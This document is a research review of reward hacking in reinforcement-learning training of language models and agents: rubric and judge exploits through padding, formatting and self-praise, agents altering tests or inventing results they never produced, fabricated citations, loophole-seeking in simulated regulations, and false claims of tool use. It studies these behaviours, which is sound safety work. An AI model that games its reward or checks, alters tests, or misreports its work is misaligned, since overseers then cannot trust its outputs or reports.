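Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train open-weight models on medical and scientific questions. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each prompt has its own rubric, in which criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$. A language model acts as the verifier and sets $g_k=1$ if the criterion holds for the answer and $g_k=0$ if it doesn't. The reward is

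$$R=\frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{k:\,w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A criterion has a positive weight if it describes something the answer should contain and a negative weight if it describes a fault. Every weight in the data for these experiments was positive, so the second sum is zero and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the verifier accepts. A rubric could still discourage errors, but only through a positively weighted criterion, such as one requiring the answer to contain no incorrect medical statements.

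Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 12,956 criteria attached to 500 medical prompts by what they require. The table also shows how fully the model met each type before and after training with the better of two verifiers.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
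| Good style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Nothing of a forbidden kind | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Half of the weight is on specific assertions, such as that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. These criteria do reward truth, because a model that states the opposite should fail them. A measure of word overlap would score both statements almost the same.

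The rubric is weaker on the rest of the answer. The model doesn't see the rubric while it writes, so it can gain reward by making many claims, some of which may match. An average rubric has about 26 criteria, so a typical one is worth a little under 4% of the reward. All the criteria against incorrect statements are together worth 3.6% on average. Roughly, then, a doubtful extra claim raises the expected reward if it is more likely to match a criterion than to be the first error the verifier catches. Further errors don't lower the reward, as with the grounding score in *From Refuse to Richness*. The untrained model met the criteria against incorrect statements only about a third of the time, so many of its answers had already lost that part of the reward.

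### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two verifiers, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training. On medical answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

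To measure hacking, they looked every 25 training steps for criteria that the verifier had started to credit since the last check. Let $N_k=1$ for these newly credited criteria, and let $J_k=1$ if all three panel members reject the credit. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k},$$

summed over all the test prompts. It is 0 if no new credit meets unanimous rejection and 1 if every one does.

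With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points under the weak verifier for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A rising rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is earning more undeserved credits. If it earns 60 deserved and 40 undeserved credits in one period, the rate is 40%. If it then stops improving and earns 20 deserved and 40 undeserved credits in the next, the rate is 67%. Other measures show that something did get worse under the weak verifier, though. The training reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, and the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell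 to 0.277. That drop is about a fifth of the gain, although the paper puts it at 25%. Under the strong verifier, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The remaining 15–21% is harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical experts on another set of answers, the strong verifier did about as well as the panel members. The panel may therefore be wrong about some of the credits that count as undeserved.

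### The same errors throughout

Replacing a weak verifier with a strong one is a reward fix, and the two runs here used the same starting model, prompts and settings. If the stronger verifier had shifted the model from some exploits to others, the two runs should show different kinds of error.

A language model classified all 53,447 undeserved credits from the four main runs. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something the answer had left out as stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the exact point. These shares barely changed during training or between verifiers, although the weaker verifier gave about seven times as many undeserved credits. This is evidence against displacement, since the stronger verifier left fewer exploits of the same kinds.

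However, the categories describe the verifier's mistake, not whether the text was true. Most cases concern things the answer omitted. A false statement could fall under the third heading, for example if an answer names the right drug with the wrong dose and the verifier checks only for the drug. If answers like that gradually replaced vague ones, the shares would stay the same.

### More complete and less accurate

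Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare the trained and untrained models without a rubric. In the medical training run with the strong verifier, the three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
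|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

After training with a reward for coverage, answers seem to have contained more incorrect claims on average, but fewer relative to their length. The scale for factual correctness counts errors per answer. A rating of 5 means one or two incorrect claims, and a rating of 3 means three or four. Interpolating between those points, the average ratings correspond to about 1.7 incorrect claims before training and 2.5 after it. Over the same period the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, so incorrect claims per thousand characters fell from about 0.8 to 0.4. This estimate is crude, because the judges gave ratings rather than exact counts and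 may overlook more errors in longer texts.

A claim-by-claim analysis of answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints supports the same conclusion. It compared each prompt only with itself, so that hard questions would not distort the result. Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was essentially uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01). So answers contained more false claims mainly because they contained more claims. On HealthBench prompts, however, the error rate per claim generally held steady or rose during training, so a small loss of reliability is possible.

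In this comparison, fixing the reward reduced the problem. With the stronger verifier, the overall rating fell by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science, and factual correctness also declined less steeply. The size of the overall decline deserves some caution, because the judges were instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Each configuration was also trained only once.

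Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sample answers, and compute how probable the same model makes those answers with and without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the warning sign is the average of

$$\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}.$$

This value is usually negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs it tracked the panel's rubric score closely, and under the weak verifier it stalled or reversed partway through. But it did not reveal problems with accuracy. Under the strong verifier it kept improving to the end, while the judges without a rubric found the answers less correct.

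### Which weaknesses does training find first?

A real verifier has many biases at once, which makes it hard to trace an exploit to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by planting a known bias. Their testbed, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\, b.$$

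Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features are certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each feature on two tasks, general instructions and medical questions, which made eight runs. In six of them, the model learned to produce the feature while the clean score levelled off or fell.

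The exploit took hold as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. To explain this range, Wang, Hao and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps and divided the odds of each feature appearing in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. The exploit took hold after step 450 for the two features with the lowest ratios (0.53 and 0.57) and by step 116 for the two with the highest (1.02 and 1.09). They propose that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it.

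This pattern rests on only six runs, but it suggests that if a verifier credits precise figures and named sources without checking them, a model might learn to exploit this early in training, because both often accompany good medical answers. The experiment doesn't test this, since none of the planted features was an invented fact. Self-praise comes closest, because a model can falsely call its own answer excellent, and it lowered task performance the most. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

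Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that in the two runs without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. The main runs kept the bonus throughout, so they don't show what a model does once its exploit is no longer rewarded. The testbed would suit the paired test described earlier, with the bonus removed in one run of the pair.

### Pages that compete for citations

Citations can also reward the owners of cited pages. AI search engines summarise web pages and link to them, so a shop gains visitors when its page is cited. Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated five rounds of competition over these citations. A program called AutoGEO used a language model to rewrite pages so that the engine would cite them. The engine's operator compared the old and new versions, inferred the rewriter's tricks, and warned its own model about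 them. The rewriter could then adapt to the warning in the next round.

In the first round, the operator inferred formatting tricks: headings, bullet points and bold type. By the third round, they included presenting claims as if they came from authentic sources and avoiding the style of an optimised page. After the early rounds, the rewritten pages were lower in quality than unaltered pages. A sample page accumulated unsupported claims and invented details over the five rounds.

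Here an exploit does seem to move from form to false content as a defence responds to it. The evidence for the move to false content is thin, though, because Xu and colleagues illustrate the growth of unsupported claims with one page and don't count them round by round. They also compare the quality of the pages with a reference that nobody rewrote, and five rounds of rewriting without any warnings might have produced the same inventions. The experiment didn't use reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about how a model's weights would change.

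Their proposed remedy is a reward for supported content. The operator compares each rewritten page with its original and counts $n$, the number of facts that the original supports and the rewrite makes more prominent. For a pair of earphones, an eight-hour battery life counts if it is on the original page, but "industry-leading" doesn't. The page then earns a credit of

$$\lambda\,\min(c_{\max},\,c_n n),$$

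where $c_n$ is the credit per fact, $c_{\max}$ caps the total, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. The operator subtracts this credit from the page's suspicion score and places the least suspicious pages first. After five rounds, a language model rated the factuality of the pages at 0.82 on average, compared with 0.78 under warnings alone.

Xu and colleagues examined what the rewrites had added and found that the original supported most of the factual details, but most of the attributions and appeals to authority could not be verified. A reward for mentioning sources would therefore mainly have credited unverifiable claims. They also let the rewriter create a second page that supported its invented claims. When the check relied on that page, it missed a substantial share of them. Checking against the original prevents this, but it measures only whether the original supports a claim.

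### Fake citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi counted invented sources directly. He registered his predictions and methods before querying any model, so he could not choose the analysis to suit the result. The study uses 900 questions, split evenly across US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each subject has three levels of difficulty, with 100 questions that call for a well-known work, 100 for a real but rarely cited one, and 100 for a work that doesn't exist. He checked the invented titles against several catalogues and rejected any that resembled a real one, so any citation a model gives for those questions is fake.

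He tested four checkpoints from each of three open-weight model families. The first was the base model, which has had only pretraining. The others came after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and at the end of training. In two of the families, the final step was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Every checkpoint answered every question under four different prompts, giving 43,200 answers. A program looked up the citations in public catalogues, and a language model with web search examined those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation.

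On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Much of the increase happened because the models cited sources more often. In the OLMo 2 family, the share of answers with a citation rose from 5.3% for the base model to 76.3% for the final version.

Most of the rise in fabricated answers occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated answer were 10.0 times as high after that step, 17.1 times after preference optimisation and 17.0 times after the final step. Preference optimisation may have increased fabrication somewhat, but the final step made almost no difference. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning in general promotes fabrication, although rewards for checkable tasks are quite unlike a reward for citing sources.

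Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works. He reasoned that if models fabricate only because they can't recall a reference, they should behave much the same whether the work is obscure or doesn't exist. If training rewards fabrication, their behavior should differ between the two cases, because only the obscure work has a real reference.

The prediction failed. The odds of fabrication for questions about obscure works, relative to those about well-known works, grew by a factor of only 1.09 per stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). The design had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered, so it could have missed a real one. He then added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance of detection to 83%, and the factor fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from his prediction.

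Naboulsi concludes that this weakens the case for reward hacking. It doesn't refute every version of that case, because a reward that merely counted citations would favour them on all questions and so could also produce a broad rise. But a broad rise has other possible explanations, and the failed prediction was the part of the study that might have distinguished between the explanations.

### What a request for citations does

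His clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One version asks only the question, and another also asks for at least two academic citations. The table shows the estimated share of fabricated answers.

| Models | No request | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, and by more than 40 points in each subject. The models stayed the same, so the request must have caused the rise.

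Asking for citations might lead to longer answers, which have room for more mistakes. To control for length, Naboulsi used a third prompt that requested a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Under that prompt, post-trained models fabricated in 45.5% of answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when the prompt requested citations, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. His original checking procedure, which accepted too many citations as real, gave smaller differences of 33.5 points in the main comparison and 12.6 points in the comparison with the third prompt.

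The number of citations matters more than length. If 40% of citations were fake, independently of one another, going from one citation to two would raise the share of answers with at least one fake citation from 40% to 64%. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the odds ratio for the difference between base and post-trained models fell from about 102 to 9.5. With fifteen checkpoints, it fell from 6.75 to 2.28. Some of the effect seems to remain, but the adjustment can't cleanly separate it from the effect of citation count because the request itself changes the number of citations.

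Fabrication fell among the three original base models because they mostly stopped citing when the prompt asked them to cite. A fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, responded like a post-trained model, and its share of fabricated answers rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. With that model and two other additions, the main difference is 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models is almost unchanged.

Under the last of the four prompts, models were asked for citations but also told that it is better to express uncertainty than to guess. Across all twelve checkpoints, 31.9% of answers included at least one citation under this prompt, compared with 67.7% under the neutral one. How often a model cites sources therefore depends heavily on what the prompt presents as acceptable.

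### Would a reward for citations favour the models that invent them?

Naboulsi built a simple stand-in for a reward model that uses only four features of an answer: how many citations it has, whether their format is correct, whether the authors sound plausible, and whether the journals sound plausible. It has no information about whether the cited works exist. He trained it on answers from one group of models, then used it to compare answers from base and final versions in another model family. It rated the final version higher 85.8% of the time.

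Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%, and 856 of the 904 pairs were ties, so the stand-in was hardly affected by how scholarly the citations looked. This shows that a crude reward for citing sources would favour the models that fabricate more, though not that their developers used one.

Instruction-following is still the main alternative explanation. The length-only prompt can't rule it out because it doesn't ask for sources. Naboulsi therefore answers his question about reward hacking with "possibly, but not proven".

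The two explanations overlap, because if training rewards a model for following instructions and nobody checks the citations, a fake citation counts as following the instruction. It is unclear whether checking citations during training would reduce fabrication.

Ignorance does not fully explain fake citations. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on internal activations could tell fake citations from real ones on new questions. It scored 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434, no better than chance. The model's activations contain information that separates fake citations from real ones, but the model does not fully use it in its answers. Naboulsi does not conclude from this that the model knows which citations are fake.

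The absolute rates in this study are less certain than the differences. Naboulsi labelled 150 citations by hand and found that the automated process caught 78% of the fake ones, and that 78% of those it flagged were fake. The language model that checked citations also became stricter partway through, and the share it marked as fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1% although the mix of material hadn't changed. He found no sign that this affected one training stage more than another.

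### Systems that search before they answer

Unlike the models in the citation study, deep-research agents have access to a search engine. They write long reports with many sources, so coverage and citation are both central to their task. Developers have begun to train them with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues discuss how fixed rubrics can miss new behaviour, and cite DR Tulu, a 2025 deep-research system whose rubrics change during training.

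Search should reduce fabrication, because an agent can copy a real reference instead of composing one, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, even though they query a database of cases before answering. That range can't be applied directly to long research reports, because the tools answer individual legal questions and hallucination covers more than invented citations.

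Because such reports have so many citations, a study of these agents would need to give both the share of citations that are fake and the share of reports that contain at least one. If each citation independently had a 2% chance of being fake, a report with 40 citations would have a 55% chance of containing at least one fake.

Such a study would also have to check what each source says. An agent with search results can easily cite a real page for a claim that the page doesn't make, and the claim then looks better supported than one with an invented reference. Naboulsi planned to count these cases separately, but the language model that checked the citations never put any in that category, so his rates cover only sources it judged not to exist.

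## Does the same shift appear in judged answers, coding and tool use?

To check a citation, someone has to find and read the cited work. Code is easier to check because a program can run it, and a log can record every tool an agent uses. After a reward fix on such tasks, researchers can see whether the model does the intended work, switches to another exploit or makes something up. Most experiments have measured the first two outcomes, and very few have counted false statements.

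### A new judge and no further exploit

Short factual questions are also fairly easy to check, because each one comes with a reference answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit found by accident during a project on teaching models when to abstain. The project trained four open-weight models with each of four mixtures of rewards, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. Twelve of the runs used questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. For those questions, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct. Wrong answers and abstentions earned 0.

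Eleven of the twelve runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. In a closer analysis of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge accepted 47 answers (31.3%), and Su doesn't explain the gap. Only ten of the 150 answers (6.7%) contained the reference answer. Before training, the judge had accepted eight answers and twelve had contained the reference, so the model had become no better at the questions.

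The model had learned to write longer answers full of headers, bullet points and bold type. On HotpotQA, 55% of its answers included a "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. Su calls these sections fabricated but doesn't count the false statements in them. If the sections supplied invented background for wrong answers, fabrication was part of the exploit before anyone changed the judge.

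Random variation in the judge can't explain the result, because GPT-4o accepted 32% to 34% of the same answers each time Su reran it. To test whether formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to finished answers without changing their content, then had the judge grade them again. In a second test, GPT-5 did the reformatting. The table gives the percentage of answers the judge accepted.

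| Qwen3-4B | Test questions | Original answers | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
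| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting raised the two normal models' scores every time, by 7 to 17 points. According to Su, the third model gained little because its answers already had the style that the judge favoured. That explanation fits three of the third model's four results, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points, nearly as much as for the others.

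Formatting also seems to explain only part of the exploit. On SimpleQA, the trained model's original answers scored 26 points higher than the untrained model's, and having GPT-4o reformat the untrained model's answers closed about half of that gap. The rest could come from subtler style differences or from the "Key context" sections. Formatting may not account for all of the half that closed, because GPT-4o knows far more than a 4-billion-parameter model and may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Su doesn't report a check for this.

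Su's team then replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt that has the judge check only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su reports that the team has since trained many more combinations of model, data and prompt without seeing reward hacking again.

This is informal evidence against displacement, since the fix apparently ended one exploit and no other took its place. But the exploit had appeared in only one of the twelve runs that used the old judge. If each run had a 1 in 12 chance of producing it, twenty further runs would have about an 18% chance of all avoiding it even without the fix, and Su doesn't say how many runs followed the fix. The post also doesn't describe repeating the original run with only the judge changed. And because the team uses the new judge for evaluation too, an exploit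 that gradually inflated its scores could go unnoticed.

### Hardened environments and penalties

In coding and tool use, developers can often remove the opportunity to cheat instead of changing the reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much this helps. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked as agents on multi-step tasks, such as cleaning a dataset and training a classifier on it, or tracing a fault through server logs. A grader that the agents couldn't access recomputed the results to decide whether each run had succeeded. Separately, fixed rules searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit. A run could count as both successful and exploitative, for example if the agent copied a correct answer from a file that wasn't part of the task.

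Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways, first one at a time and then together.

| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
| Strict output checks and protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four changes | 0.8% |

Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% in the original environment to 82.8% with all four changes. If the agents had needed their exploits to get correct results, success could have fallen by more than 5 points. Most of them apparently did the tasks properly once they could no longer use the exploits.

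The results for single changes also count against displacement. Each change lowered the total by between 20% and 42%, but the total would have fallen little if the agents had moved to another exploit whenever one was unavailable. An agent could still have moved to an exploit that the rules miss, so Thaman treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

The benchmark partly measures fabrication, because its most common kind of exploit, sequence manipulation, includes both skipping required steps and inventing their results. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero reported plausible accuracy figures for a classifier it had never trained. Sequence manipulation made up 31% of all exploits, or roughly 2% of runs in the original environment. In the hardened environment, all six kinds of exploit together came to 0.8% of runs, so sequence manipulation must have become rarer even if it accounted for every remaining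 exploit. But the figures don't separate invented results from skipped steps. The rules also cover only files and commands, so they would miss an agent that did its work honestly and then described it falsely to the user.

The exploit rates that Thaman gives for the thirteen individual models average 4.6%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 6.5%, so some of these figures may be unreliable. A more basic limit is that Thaman tested finished models rather than training them in the hardened environment, so they had no chance to learn from hundreds of failed attempts what the new checks miss. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

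Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied what happens while two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, are trained with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models alter the tests, so a model could earn the full 3.5 without solving anything, but they didn't prompt the models to do this.

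They compared several ways of discouraging this. One was a penalty whenever another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged that an output exploited the tests. The most effective used the trained model's own internal activations. Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and computed the average difference between the activations for the two. They then scored each output by how far its activations pointed in that direction. If the score is $z$ standard deviations above the average for its group, with $z>0$, the reward $r$ becomes

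$$r'=r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Other outputs keep their full reward.

The next table gives the results in per cent. "Exploits" is how often the trained model altered the tests when it could, and "solved" is the share of test problems it solved when it couldn't alter the tests.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, exploits | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, exploits | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
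|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Access, no penalty | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Access, penalty from a judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Access, penalty from activations | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |

Both penalties reduced exploits and recovered much of the lost programming ability, so the model replaced at least some of the exploits with real solutions. Neither penalty worked as well as training the model without access to the tests.

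For Phi-4-mini, raising the penalty strength $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 cut the exploit rate from 84.0% to 24.9%. The rewards suggest that if a penalty only shrinks the reward for an exploit, the exploit can remain the best option for a model that can't solve the problem. For a successful exploit that scores one standard deviation above average, $\alpha=1$ lowers the reward from 3.5 to about 0.94, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails the tests. With $\alpha=2$, the exploit's reward falls to about −1.6.

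A detector that misses some exploits creates the same difficulty. Suppose it catches 90% of them and reduces their reward to 0.5, while the rest keep the full 3.5. An exploit then earns $0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8$ on average. An honest program that always compiles and passes the tests with probability $s$ earns $0.5+3s$, which is more than the exploit earns only if $s$ is above 10%. Phi-4-mini's 15.2% is high enough, but Llama-3.2-3B's 6.8% is not. Training against an imperfect detector can also teach a model to hide its exploits, so a rise in honest solutions is better evidence of success than a fall in detected exploits.

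Wu and Tang did not measure false statements. A model that stopped altering the tests might have started adding comments claiming that its broken code handled every case, and neither column of the table would show this.

### From one exploit to another

In Wu and Tang's runs without a penalty, many outputs in roughly the first ten steps altered the tests but earned no reward, because the model's own program failed the altered tests too. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. They then went back to altering the tests and settled on a different method that worked. This pattern appeared in both models with each of five random seeds.

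Nobody applied a fix in these runs. The first exploit failed by itself, which left the model in much the same position as if a fix had blocked the exploit. The model then tried honest work and turned to another exploit when honest work earned too little reward.

Two further experiments support that explanation. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to exploits. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, did return to exploits. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10 of the 256 outputs per step, the honest period got shorter and the second exploit appeared sooner. This is unusually direct causal evidence because the limit changed only how much the model could learn from honest solutions.

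Thaman's results are consistent with this, although they come from finished models. Each task in the benchmark has a harder version, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical successful honest run took 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. All thirteen models exploited the harder versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The change for Claude is too small to be reliable by itself.

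If the same holds for fabrication, a fix should be most likely to produce invented answers on questions the model can rarely answer correctly, as with the support model that can't open the billing record. Neither study tests this, because altering a test file is different from inventing a fact.

A programming exercise has few enough opportunities to cheat that developers may be able to close them all, but laws and contracts have many more. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model against simulated regulations and patched each loophole as the model found it. (This is not the Meta team that trained content moderators.) Their test suite, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings, including 32 taken from real regulations that once had loopholes, with the later amendments removed.

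The model reads the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, and writes a plan in plain language. A second language model translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The reward for training is

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the plan breaks a patch or is malformed},\\ 0.5+q & \text{if it is valid but sets no new record},\\ 1+q & \text{if it is valid and beats the best score so far},\end{cases}$$

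where $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how the plan's score ranks within its group. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch against it and adds the patch to the next prompt. Each patch is in effect a small reward fix, because it cuts the reward for that strategy to zero.

Most runs lasted 10 iterations, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100.

| Simulated rules | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score | Real amendments rediscovered |
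|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout the long runs, but later ones scored lower. In three of the five settings, the best score came within the first 12 iterations. Many later plans reused the mechanism of an earlier loophole and changed only enough to comply with the wording of the patch, much as *LongWriter-Zero* reworded its repeated paragraphs. In the final iteration, though, the pass rate was 0% in four settings and 17% in the fifth, which suggests that almost every new plan broke one of the rules the patches had added.

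Liu and colleagues multiplied all the scoring deductions, such as the 10 points for removed social media content and the 100 for a suspended account, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first loophole, but the model still rediscovered about as many of the real amendments, probably because a plan that never triggers a deduction loses nothing when the deduction grows. They also tried the drift penalty at five strengths in three of the settings. The share of amendments rediscovered stayed between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.70 without the penalty.

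This is good evidence that a model can keep shifting to new exploits when developers block them one at a time. It is less clear how much of that shift the patches caused. A version that saw the growing list of patches but received no training rediscovered 43% of the real amendments, compared with 61% for the trained model, so training clearly contributed. But Liu and colleagues' baselines don't include a training run without patches, which would isolate the patches' effect.

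However, the exploits did not shift toward false statements in any way the study measured. They obeyed the letter of the rules. Liu and colleagues examined one airline plan in detail and found no invented tools or enforcement procedures. They do say that some plans from a comparison method, which evolved its prompts without training the model, relied on invented institutional detail. A language model rated those plans as more severe than the trained model's but less feasible (for the historical regulations, 1.9 against 2.8 out of 4).

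SocioHack's scoring method may explain this. The score depends on the consequences of actions from a fixed list, so a false claim in a plan neither raises nor lowers it unless the claim changes which actions the second model recognises. Nobody counted the false claims. The airline plan recommends booking in a browser's private mode to get cheaper fares, a popular tip with little evidence behind it.

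### Invented actions and tool results

An agent can also falsely claim to have done work, such as running a test or searching a database. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported this behaviour in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Interconnects' commentary on the model, *OpenAI's o3*, suggests this may have happened because training rewarded successful tool calls, some of which may have been fake. This is an outsider's guess, and it concerns the original reward rather than a fix to it.

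*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives experimental evidence that a reward can teach a model to misreport its own work. It describes four training environments with deliberate flaws. In the one that involved self-evaluation, models learned to claim that their answers were correct when they were not. Here too, the false claims came from the original reward. In some of the environments, standard measures of performance held steady or improved while the exploit spread. Some exploits also persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had learned them by imitation.

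A reward that checks only the final result doesn't penalise false claims about how an agent reached it. Suppose two agents both produce working code, but one falsely claims to have run the full set of tests. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the honest report. A fix that required agents to describe their checks could even favour the false report, if a judge preferred answers that mention testing and nobody compared the descriptions with the log. No experiment described here has tested such a fix.

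Developers now test for invented actions directly. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts them as "input hallucination", which covers ignoring instructions in the prompt, making up the contents of files and pretending to have a tool. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores for two such tests. When a request needed a tool that the model didn't have, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating 84.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model. When the prompt lacked necessary context, the figures were 93.8% and 80.8%. Earlier models often made up both a tool call and its result, whereas Mythos Preview said that it had no such tool and offered an alternative.

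Models' reports on their coding work have improved too. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any previous model to leave flaws in code unreported. For the models released in June 2026, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are a developer's measurements of its own models, and the percentages come second-hand from a consultancy's blog.

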